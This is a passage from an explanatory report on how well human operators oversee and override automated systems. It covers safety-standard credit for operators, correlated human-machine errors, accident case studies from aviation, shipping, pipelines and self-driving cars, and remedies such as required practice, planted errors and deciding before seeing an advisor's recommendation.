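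IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, limits how much risk reduction a plant can credit to an operator. According to IEC guidance (2003), a plant may claim that an operator responding to an alarm reduces a risk by a factor of up to 10 without meeting the full standard. The plant must document the required response, show that there is enough time for it and make sure the operator is trained. To claim a larger reduction, it must design the whole chain to the standard, from the sensor and alarm to the operator and the valve. Britain's Health and Safety Executive applies the same limit in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, last updated in 2020.

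A factor of 10 corresponds to a catch rate of 90%. The people who supervised a coding agent fixed 39% of its silent defects, a factor of about 1.6. The limit applies to an operator who has heard an alarm, and the slipping stirrer sets off none, so this result doesn't show that the limit is too generous. But an engineer who credited the operator with a factor of 10 for catching wrong feed recommendations would be applying the limit to a different task.

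The layers also have to be independent. Slides on these analyses from the Health and Safety Executive's laboratory (HSL, 2016) list cases in which the regulator would not accept credit for an operator, including when the operator relies on the control system's own sensor and display, or has other demands on their time. Both cases probably apply to the reactor operator, who judges the advisor's recommendations partly by the same temperature reading that the advisor uses, and who also has paperwork to do.

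Engineers who want a more specific figure can use human reliability analysis, which estimates the probability that a person will fail at a task. In the version described by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, analysts classify the task as diagnosis or action, rate the conditions that affect performance, calculate an error probability and adjust it for dependence on earlier errors. They have little operating experience to base these numbers on. In a report for EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, Parry says scepticism about very low results has led analysts to set minimum values. HSE warns that the methods need experts to apply them and are prone to user error.

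Measuring the catch rate directly would be better, but it gets harder as the advisor improves because errors become rarer. If the reactor advisor makes a recommendation every five minutes and one in 1,000 is wrong, it makes an error about every three and a half days. Estimating a 20% catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 60 errors, or seven months of continuous running, and someone would have to identify the wrong recommendations. The plant might well have updated the advisor by then. Pointing out that a person reviews every recommendation is much easier. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) criticises organisations for treating a reviewer's presence as evidence of control, and proposes that they test what the reviewer can do.

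### Why the protection doesn't simply multiply

Even for two machines, multiplying the factors can be badly wrong. The IEC guidance describes a shutdown system that reduces risk by a factor of about 3,300. It says it is incorrect to assume that two such systems together would reduce risk by the product, a factor of over 10 million. Both systems might contain the same design mistake, or the same frost might block both.

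A person and an advisor can fail on the same cases because those cases are hard, even if neither influences the other. In the earlier example of 1,000 batches, the advisor chose wrongly in 10 and the operator, working alone, in 50. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in one batch out of 2,000. But suppose that 100 of the 1,000 batches are hard, and that these include all 10 of the advisor's mistakes and 40 of the operator's. The operator is then wrong in 40% of the hard batches, so both will be wrong in about 4 batches out of 1,000, eight times as many as if their mistakes were unrelated.

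Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, express this as

P(both fail) = P(machine fails) × P(person fails) + covariance.

The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for the machine tend to be hard for the person too, and negative when they tend to be easy for the person. In the batch example it is 0.0035, seven times the product of the two error rates.

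Human reliability analysts have long made a similar adjustment when one human error makes the next more likely. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) has five levels of dependence. It is meant for successive human actions, so applying it to an advisor and an operator is only an analogy, but it shows how much the assumed level of dependence matters. The table uses an advisor that is wrong 1% of the time and an operator whose own error rate, *k*, is 5%.

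| Dependence | Operator's chance of failing when the advisor is wrong | Value | Wrong decisions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 5% | 5 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 9.8% | 10 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 18.6% | 19 |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 52.5% | 53 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

These formulas have little evidence behind them. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the handbook gave no documented basis for its values and recommended revising them, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park used student operators' errors on a nuclear simulator to estimate dependence for eight pairs of actions. Their estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, compared with 5% for THERP's "low" dependence and 50% for its "high". The estimates are very rough because each rests on only one or two trials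 in which both actions failed.

People and models may find different cases hard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses Knight and Leveson's finding that separate human teams make related mistakes when they write the same program, but argues that a person and a model might share fewer mistakes because they learn from different data in different ways. For instance, small changes to an image that reliably fool a model have much less effect on people. But in Berger and colleagues' data, people who had not seen the AI's advice still shared many of its mistakes. Seeing the advice may not help them avoid these mistakes either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two best answers made people more accurate when the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong.

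Ignoring the overlap between a person's evidence and the machine's does more harm as the machine improves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines their own evidence with an AI's as if the two were unrelated. If the person's evidence, the AI's evidence and the general knowledge the person starts with are all equally informative, the formulas imply that the person improves on the AI alone as long as the overlap is below 0.75, on a scale where 0 means none. If the AI's evidence is instead ten times as informative, the limit falls to about 0.05.

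When an advisor improves, the operator may also catch a smaller share of its errors, even if the operator hasn't changed. Strigini and colleagues give an example with software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, using made-up numbers that they describe as realistic in size. Of the patients with cancer, 90% are easy cases and 10% are difficult. The software misses 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. When it misses a cancer, the reader also misses it 18% of the time in easy cases and 90% of the time in difficult ones. The reader therefore catches 54% of the cancers that the software misses.

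If engineers make the software ten times better on easy cases, most of its remaining misses are difficult cancers, and the reader's catch rate drops to 20% even though the reader is just as attentive and skilled as before. The share of cancers that the reader and software miss together falls only from 18.9% to 18.7%. If the engineers instead make the software ten times better on difficult cases, the catch rate rises to 78% and the share of missed cancers falls to 17.1%. Even with perfect software, that share would still be 16.6%, because the reader sometimes dismisses a cancer the software has marked.

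A hospital could easily overlook this if it measured only the software's accuracy. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without such software. They warned that common ways of assessing computer aids can miss the harm the aids do to some decisions. For the reactor, the example suggests that engineers should work first on the errors operators are least likely to catch, such as the slipping stirrer, even if other errors are more common and easier to fix.

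## What do accidents and operating records since 1983 show?

Few plants have enough errors to measure how often operators catch them, but records show how people have coped when real machines failed. Accident reports are the most detailed of these records. Strauch, a former accident investigator, matched several accidents to Bainbridge's predictions in his 2017 tribute to her, but the official reports support some matches better than others.

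### An autopilot that hid the trouble

In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The captain knew about the engine almost immediately, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986). The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. Pilots normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not use the rudder, so it turned the control wheel further and further to the left. The captain was watching the falling airspeed and did not have his hands on the wheel.

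After 3 minutes and 40 seconds, he switched off the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft had already rolled more than 45° to the right. An instrument beside the airspeed indicator showed the roll, but he had not noticed it. The aircraft dived into cloud, where he could no longer tell which way up it was. He regained control at about 9,500 feet after seeing the horizon. Two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries.

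Bainbridge warned that a good controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, and this accident is a clear example. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the coming loss of control. The investigators thought that if the captain had flown by hand, as his training recommended after an engine problem, he would probably have felt the growing imbalance.

The accident is weaker evidence that attention fades over a long watch, though Strauch also uses it to show this. The captain had returned to duty two or three hours earlier after a five-hour break, and he was alert to the engine trouble. The NTSB considered boredom, monotony and fatigue but found that his performance did not support them as causes. It blamed distraction and too much reliance on the autopilot. The investigators also found that the captain disconnected the autopilot, whereas Strauch writes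 that it disconnected itself. The captain therefore chose when to take over, but he did not know how bad the situation was.

### A takeover that made things worse

The cruise ship *Crown Princess* left Port Canaveral, Florida, in July 2006 with 4,545 people on board. The NTSB's *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008) describes how the captain and his deputy switched on the automatic steering and found the ship wandering around its course. It was going nearly full speed in shallow water, which makes steering less predictable. The steering system was also on its bad-weather setting, which allows larger swings, although the sea was calm. The two officers left that setting unchanged and raised the limit on rudder movement from 5° to 10°, which allowed even larger swings. They then handed over to the second officer and left the bridge.

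About two minutes later, the second officer saw a high rate of turn to the left and switched to manual steering. He meant to turn right but turned the wheel left. For about a minute he turned it back and forth, by as much as 45°, faster than the rudders could follow. The ship had been turning at nearly 20° per minute under automatic control, and it reached 80° per minute under manual control. It leaned about 24°, throwing people and furniture across the decks and injuring 298.

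Bainbridge predicted almost exactly this swinging when an out-of-practice operator takes over. But it's hard to blame automation for eroding the second officer's skill. He had just spent two and a half weeks on a ship in Alaska where, he told investigators, the crew mostly steered by hand. The NTSB found nothing in his training or background that explained his steering, although it thought he lacked the skills to handle a ship in an emergency. Professional Mariner's *Sharp heeling of cruise ship caused by steering mistake, NTSB says* reports that he had never before switched a ship from automatic to manual steering, so he may never have acquired the skill in the first place.

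The second officer also said he had earlier asked the captain whether he wanted to return to hand steering, and that the captain had declined. Investigators could not confirm this from the bridge recording. If it is true, one officer had doubted the machine while the ship was still easy to control, but lacked the authority to override it.

### Four minutes over the Atlantic

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand at night, in turbulence, while the captain was resting. French investigators later simulated what would have happened if nobody had touched the controls. According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but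 changed little in height or pitch.

Instead, the pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. Within a minute the aircraft had climbed and begun to stall, meaning the air no longer flowed smoothly enough over the wings to hold it up. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The co-pilots noticed at once that they had lost their airspeed readings and said so, but they never recognised the stall. Neither had practised flying by hand or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. As with the second officer on the *Crown Princess*, the clearest gap was in their training, though years of flying on autopilot would have given them little chance to learn these skills in flight.

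The pilots' displays made the situation harder to understand. No message indicated that the airspeed readings disagreed. The flight director repeatedly disappeared and returned, and for about ten seconds it was set for a climb of 6,000 feet per minute. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. But the computers treated the sensors used for that warning as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning could stop while the aircraft was still deep in a stall.

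The aircraft's safety case had relied on the assumption that pilots who lost their airspeed readings would keep control, quickly diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. The BEA concluded that this assumption had failed. It also pointed out that these steps depend on one another, because pilots who lose control at the start cannot then diagnose the fault.

### Alarms that people explained away

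In July 2010 an Enbridge oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan. Alarms went off in the company's control room in Edmonton, Canada, as they should have. The operators attributed them to column separation, a gap in the liquid inside the pipe, which they thought they could close by pumping in more oil. They restarted the line twice, and learned of the rupture from a phone call more than 17 hours after it happened. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) estimates that 843,444 gallons escaped, 81% of it during the restarts.

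The operators' explanation was plausible. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports that the same line had three column separations in the previous 12 months. Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert, told the site that leak alarms are false 99 times out of 100. Operators with that experience would need strong evidence to believe an alarm, much like the people in the luggage experiments who rarely found a tool.

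They called in supervisors, who could not diagnose the problem either. Strauch links this to Bainbridge's warning that a supervisor will be as out of practice as the operator. According to the investigators he quotes, a subordinate with a convincing explanation effectively became the team's leader, and the others interpreted the alarms to fit that explanation.

Enbridge had made this mistake before. The Tyee (2012) quotes the NTSB's account of a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, in which operators blamed column separation and faulty instruments and pumped oil into the broken pipe for more than an hour. The company then introduced a 10-minute limit. In 2010 its staff did not follow approved procedures, according to the National Energy Board, the Canadian regulator. Such a limit can make up for poor understanding, but only if operators stop after ten minutes even when they feel sure that nothing is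 wrong.

### A driver who was looking at a phone

In March 2018 an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator in the driver's seat, when it hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*. At its final speed of 39 mph, the car would travel nearly 100 metres in that time. But the software failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision.

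According to the NTSB, the operator had been watching a phone throughout the trip and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* reports that investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. So the operator probably had the skill and the time to override the machine, but did not notice the need to.

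Drivers of ordinary cars look at their phones too, but they cannot do it for most of a journey without leaving the road. The Uber operator had been doing so for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB, and the car had kept steering itself until then. Uber had also left the operator more hazards to catch by switching off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, METRO Magazine reports. The NTSB criticised the company for supervising its operators badly and doing too little about complacency.

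### What the five accidents have in common

| Accident | What the operator lacked | Where it fits Bainbridge's argument | Causes the argument does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Airlines, 1985 | Noticing the roll | The controller hid a growing fault | The failed engine; not following training |
| *Crown Princess*, 2006 | Understanding the steering; skill in correcting it | Takeover set the process swinging | Wrong settings; high speed in shallow water |
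| Air France, 2009 | Understanding the stall; skill at high altitude | Takeover came when the task was hardest | Blocked probes; confusing displays and warnings |
| Marshall, 2010 | Understanding the alarms | Supervisors could not diagnose the fault either | Frequent false alarms; ignored procedures |
| Tempe, 2018 | Noticing the pedestrian | Watching for rare events failed | A phone; emergency braking switched off |

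Deskilling is the hardest part of Bainbridge's argument to find in these reports. Operators on the *Crown Princess* and the Air France flight handled the controls badly, but investigators had no earlier measurements showing that these operators had once been more skilled. The reports contain much stronger evidence that operators did not understand what the machine was doing.

Lack of time also mattered less than one might expect. The China Airlines captain had over three minutes, the pipeline staff had all night, and even the Uber operator probably had enough time. Only the Air France co-pilots and the second officer on the *Crown Princess* had to respond correctly within the first minute. More time would therefore have done little to help most of these operators unless something had also changed what they were looking at or what they believed.

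In two of the accidents, the pipeline alarms and the Air France stall warning were correct, but people failed to act on them. At Marshall, a whole control room saw the alarms and explained them away, whereas Bainbridge had worried that nobody would be watching. Those operators wrongly overrode the machine, which is a different error from automation bias, and telling them to be more sceptical of machines would have made it worse.

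### Successes that leave no report

Strauch chose accidents that illustrate Bainbridge's argument, and investigators had reported on them only because something had gone badly wrong. Such cases can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how often it happens. When an officer prevents an accident by calmly centring the wheel and slowing the ship, investigators don't write a report.

The shipping industry did not record most of its near misses. Cruise lines did not have to tell the authorities or the manufacturers when a ship leaned sharply without causing serious harm, and the NTSB found that manufacturers sometimes learned of such incidents from the news. For its inquiry, the board collected 13 cases involving ships with this kind of navigation system. Technical faults alone caused five. In others, officers had misused the system, including a 2001 case in which someone entered a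 heading 180° away from the intended one and 28 people were hurt.

Two of the accident reports include successes. On the China Airlines 747, the same engine had lost power on two flights earlier that week, and both crews dealt with it and flew on to their destinations.

The BEA examined 13 other flights on which an A330 or its sister aircraft, the A340, lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. All 13 stayed within safe limits, even though one had wrong readings for more than three minutes, over three times as long as the flight that crashed. Most of the crews kept the aircraft steady or descended a little until the readings came back. Four crews did not correctly identify the problem, and the investigators found no sign that any crew had used the official procedure. An airline that checked only whether these flights stayed safe would not have noticed that its pilots weren't following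 the procedure.

These figures show that ordinary pilots could usually survive this takeover, and that they did so by making few changes rather than by diagnosing the fault. One crew in 14 isn't a reliable failure rate, though, because the investigators left out several other events for lack of data, and a crash is far more likely to be studied than an uneventful recovery.

Pilots have also saved aircraft from errors by the automation. In 2008 a faulty sensor unit on a Qantas A330 sent bad data to the flight computers, which twice pushed the nose down over the Indian Ocean off Western Australia. The first dive injured more than a hundred people before the crew could respond. The crew recovered from both dives and landed safely.

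The broadest survey is a 2013 report on flight-deck automation by PARC/CAST, a joint group of American regulators, airlines, manufacturers and pilots. It drew partly on cockpit observations from thousands of normal flights, so its evidence was not limited to flights where something went wrong. Its first finding was that pilots frequently reduce safety and operational risks, and that the aviation system is designed to rely on this. It also found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automation and may be reluctant to intervene.

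In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), NASA's Jon Holbrook and colleagues used that report's estimate that pilots deal with a malfunction on 20% of normal flights. From this they calculated more than 150,000 successes for every accident blamed on human error. The figure usefully balances lists of disasters, but it provides little evidence about overriding automation. Many malfunctions are minor faults that a checklist covers, and nobody knows how many would have led to an accident if the pilots had done nothing.

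### Does safer flying refute the argument?

Airliners became much more automated after Bainbridge wrote, and flying became much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety*, estimate that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from one in 750,000 boardings in 1978–1987 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, an 18-fold improvement.

This is strong evidence that automation has not made flying more dangerous overall. Bainbridge didn't claim that it had. Her argument concerns what happens when the operator is needed, and total accidents can fall even if takeovers become more dangerous. Suppose an airline industry has 100 accidents in a decade, 10 of them caused by botched takeovers. Thirty years later it has 10 accidents in a decade, 4 of them caused by botched takeovers. Flying is ten times safer, and even takeover accidents have become rarer, but their share has risen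 from 10% to 40%. If takeovers are now much less frequent, each one might also have become more dangerous.

The trend doesn't show how much automation contributed, either. Over the same period, engines became more reliable, airliners acquired systems that warn of collisions with terrain and other aircraft, and airlines changed how crews train and work together. Many of these improvements help pilots notice danger without taking over the flying.

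The record counts against the stronger reading of Bainbridge's paper, that keeping an operator for emergencies is bound to fail. Airlines have kept pilots for this purpose for four decades while deaths have fallen. They also spend heavily on simulators, licence tests and second pilots, as Bainbridge would have wanted. A chemical plant or hospital that gives its staff an advisor but none of this support can't assume it will get similar results.

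### Cars with a watching driver

Partial automation in cars puts ordinary people in the position Bainbridge described, with no licence test for supervising the machine. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by American insurers, and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of Nissan and BMW cars and concluded that there was little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The Insurance Institute had earlier found that automatic emergency braking, which corrects the mistakes of a person who is driving, cuts rear-end crashes by about half. Most of that benefit seems to disappear when the system drives and the person has to correct its mistakes.

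The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because emergency braking is designed to prevent a particular kind of crash, while carmakers sell partial automation mainly for comfort. Drivers also choose when to switch partial automation on, often on motorways, where crashes are already rare. The lack of a clear benefit also doesn't show that it causes harm.

Regulators' data show more directly how drivers fail when they are supposed to be watching. In 2024 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of 956 reported crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot system was suspected to have been in use. In 59 of the crashes it analysed, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. In most of the analysed crashes, drivers braked or steered too late or not at all. The drivers in the 59 crashes had about as long to react as the Uber operator in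 Tempe, and the takeover experiments suggest that this would often have been enough for someone who was already watching. But the figures cover only crashes, so they leave out the hazards that drivers of these cars noticed and avoided.

### Cars with no driver at all

A robotaxi has no driver on board who could become complacent. Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. Its 2024 study with the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with the number expected from human drivers. Waymo's cars had 9 property damage claims, compared with an expected 78, and 2 injury claims, compared with an expected 26.

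By June 2026 Waymo had covered more than 270 million driverless miles. Its own analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The difference is far too large to be chance, and only substantial bias in the comparison could explain it, although the company did choose where and when its cars drove. There is less evidence on deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so only about three would be expected over this distance.

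These results show that a person at the wheel is not necessary for a good safety record, so the case for keeping one has to rest on the errors that person would catch. The results don't prove that removing the driver made the cars safer. Waymo's cars have more sensors and far more capable software than a typical car with partial automation, and the company maintains them and limits where they go. An ordinary car with lane-keeping would soon crash without a driver.

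The same Fortune article reports that California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, but it then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million weekly rides on city streets.

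The 82% figure can be accurate and the suspension still justified. Crash statistics mostly reflect common situations, and a closed freeway is a rare one. Almost any human driver would have understood what the patrol cars were doing. The cars in a fleet also run the same software, so a gap in it can put several of them in the same wrong place, whereas human drivers make more varied mistakes.

Bainbridge's distinction between processes that can stop and processes that cannot helps to explain why freeways are harder for robotaxis than city streets. On a city street, a robotaxi that can't handle a situation can usually stop and wait, which is safe enough and causes little disruption. Stopping in a freeway lane creates a new danger. An airliner can't stop in flight, so the success of robotaxis is little evidence that airliners could do without pilots.

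### Where the operator's work goes

Waymo still employs people to help its cars remotely. A car can request their help with an ambiguous situation while it continues to drive itself. These workers don't need to take over in three seconds, but they join a situation they have not been following and can see only what the car's cameras and displays show them.

Many automated cars can need human help at the same time. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a junction without working lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The company said that a surge of these requests caused delays, and stationary cars added to the congestion.

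An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose one remote worker looks after 100 cars, and each car needs a minute of help every four hours. That is 25 minutes of work an hour. If a power cut makes every car ask for help every ten minutes, the same worker faces 600 minutes of work an hour. More staff would solve this, but they would spend nearly all their time waiting for something to happen, which is the job Bainbridge thought people do badly.

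The rest of the work moves to designers, who have to decide in advance what a person would have decided on the spot. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked but struck her. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, for which the programmed response was to pull over, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. A driver who had just seen someone go under the car would almost certainly have stayed put, but Cruise's engineers had not given the car a way to recognise that it should.

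## What keeps a person able to override?

Each remedy provides only part of what an operator needs to override the machine. An hour in a simulator does little for an operator who isn't watching the screen. Inserting fake errors can make operators watch, but it doesn't teach them what to do about a slipping stirrer. Most remedies also use up some of the time or money that the machine saves.

### Required practice

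The simplest way to protect a skill is to make people keep using it. American reactor operators are under one of the stricter rules. *Licenses*, a part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires them to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full plant tour and the required shift handovers, before resuming.

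Those shifts may give operators little practice at handling trouble, because a nuclear plant runs steadily most of the time. The same regulations therefore require operators to work through a long list of events, using a simulator for those they can't carry out at the plant. They practise responding to losses of coolant and electrical power every year, and to a malfunction of an automatic control system every two years. They also sit written examinations and take an annual operating test.

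Airline pilots have a looser rule about recent practice. *Pilot qualification*, another section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or an approved simulator, within the previous 90 days. It doesn't specify how much of the flight the pilot must fly by hand. Pilots who miss the minimum get more demanding practice than those who meet it, because their three takeoffs and landings must include a simulated engine failure and an instrument approach to the lowest height their airline may use. All pilots cover such emergencies in other training.

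Meeting the American minimum count doesn't guarantee that a pilot can take over well. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck and colleagues' 2014 study had averaged about three times that minimum, but a quarter of them still went outside the limits of a licence test.

The count may also protect the wrong skill. The 747 pilots tested by Casner and colleagues had the most trouble navigating and diagnosing faults. Pilots practise neither in a routine landing in good weather. A safety document from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, cites the study as showing that such cognitive skills "erode quickly" without practice. The researchers tested each pilot only once, so the study can't show how quickly the skills eroded, but the warning about which skills to practise seems right.

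An operator could easily satisfy a similar rule for the chemical reactor by clicking "accept" for 56 hours a quarter. It would make more sense to count the batches an operator runs without the advisor, and to add simulated faults such as a slipping stirrer. Practice doesn't have to come from real production. Gan and Gan cite a review in which simulators combined with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. They caution that an organisation still has to check whether such exercises reproduce the range of cases people meet in routine work.

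### Advice to fly by hand

Regulators can also encourage practice without requiring a fixed amount. In *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), the FAA told airlines that manual handling errors had increased, according to an analysis of flight data. It encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand in training and on ordinary flights when the workload was low, but did not suggest how many hours would be enough.

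Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General examined how well the FAA was protecting these skills. Its report, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand and did not know whether airlines had increased manual flying after the FAA's advice. According to PBS, the auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines, two of which actively discouraged pilots from flying by hand in normal conditions.

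Pilots were also getting fewer opportunities to practise. The FAA estimated that they used automation for 90% of flight time. Between 2010 and 2013, seven of the ten busiest American airports significantly increased their use of arrival routes that depend on satellite navigation.

The auditors also found that airlines paid too little attention to monitoring. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned it. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess it beyond listening to what pilots call out. Industry experts suggested checking whether pilots detect changes to the autopilot's settings, which would test much more directly what they notice.

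Later guidance is more detailed but still voluntary. The FAA repeated its encouragement in May 2017 (Werfelman, 2017, *Maintaining Manual Skills*). In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA tells airlines that every pilot should be fully capable of flying by hand, and that their policies should identify suitable opportunities to do so on ordinary flights.

EASA, the European regulator, is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) describes some airlines that require full automation except at takeoff and landing, and others that encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA wants airlines to record how much less precisely pilots fly by hand and to weigh that against the benefits. This is reasonable, because practice on a passenger flight puts passengers at some risk, and a pilot who is busy steering has less attention for everything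 else. But the benefits are harder to measure than the loss of precision, because they may appear only in an emergency years later.

### Planted errors

Practice does little for operators who have stopped looking for problems. One remedy is to plant fake ones so they have more to find. At airports, threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it.

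Laboratory experiments give some reason to expect planted errors to help. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues reported that several attempts to stop people from missing rare targets had failed. People did better, however, after a short burst of searching in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they were right. The improvement continued when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. The bursts mainly made people more willing to report a target, rather than better at telling targets from clutter. Planted errors might therefore lead a reactor operator to reject more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones.

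A checkpoint can fail even if its screeners work with planted images. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover American investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons through airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. The investigators carried some of these items on their bodies rather than in bags, so the result doesn't measure how well screeners read X-rays. An airport that looked only at scores on planted images would have missed these failures.

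Trainers can deliberately include automation errors in training, where they can't hurt anyone. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied 24 people running a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid. They let some participants experience a few wrong diagnoses during training and only warned the others that the aid could fail. Participants who had seen it fail checked significantly more of the readings they needed, though still not all of them. Those who later followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. The experiment was too small to show reliably whether the training also reduced the number of people misled.

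Any extra alertness may be short-lived. The programmers who supervised a coding agent seemed to lose theirs after the agent got a single task right. If that is typical, one bad experience in a training course won't keep anyone alert for a year.

Handing the work back to people from time to time might have a similar effect without fake errors. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy asked people to supervise an automatic engine monitor while they flew a simulator. Everyone was poor at catching its failures for the first 40 minutes. Some participants then did the monitoring themselves for ten minutes, and afterwards they caught significantly more of the automatic system's failures than those who had not. Bainbridge suggested something similar, a short period of manual control in each shift, to preserve skill, and it may help with attention too.

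Bainbridge rejected artificial failures because she expected operators to stop trusting the system. Airports largely avoid this problem because a fake gun in a suitcase isn't a mistake by the X-ray machine, so screeners have no reason to trust the machine less. A wrong feed rate planted as a test would look like the advisor's own mistake, and operators who saw many of them might start to reject good advice. They might also assume that any strange recommendation was a test, and reject it without asking why the stirrer's motor was drawing so little current.

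Even so, planted errors are probably the most practical way to measure a catch rate. The reactor advisor is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, so collecting 60 real errors would take about seven months. If the plant added one fake error in every 200 recommendations, it would have 60 in six weeks. The plant would need a reliable way to stop any fake that an operator accepted from reaching the feed valve. The measured catch rate would also probably be too high, because errors would be six times as common as usual. It would cover only the kinds of error that somebody had thought to plant.

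### Deciding before seeing the advice

An operator who sees the advisor's feed rate first may find it hard to form an independent view. The obvious remedy is to have them enter their own rate before the advisor's appears. This also gives them practice at choosing feed rates.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs that they called cognitive forcing functions. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their answer, some had to wait for the advice, and others saw it only if they asked.

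People with these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who received a recommendation and an explanation straight away, but they still followed it a good deal of the time. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a plant that let its operators choose their preferred screen might end up with the one that does least to prevent overreliance.

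Two later studies tested whether it matters if people see advice before or after making their own decision. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. Incorrect AI support made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging for themselves.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Deciding first seems to have made them more attached to their own answers, without making them better at recognising the AI's mistakes. It did not make them slower, though that is a common objection to deciding first.

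The rule may also have little effect in ordinary work. American regulators approved the first mammography software in 1998 for radiologists to consult after they had read the images. Lehman and colleagues (2015) later compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with or without such software. Radiologists found 85% of cancers with it and 87% without it. The records don't show how many of them looked at the images first, and the software of that period was much weaker than today's. But a written instruction to decide first doesn't guarantee better decisions.

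Deciding first is most useful if the plant treats a disagreement as a reason to investigate. In the earlier example of 1,000 batches, the operator and the advisor disagreed on about 59. An operator who compared the heat released with the ingredient added in each of those 59 batches could find nine or ten of the advisor's ten mistakes without checking the other 941. This works less well if the operator and the advisor tend to make the same mistakes.

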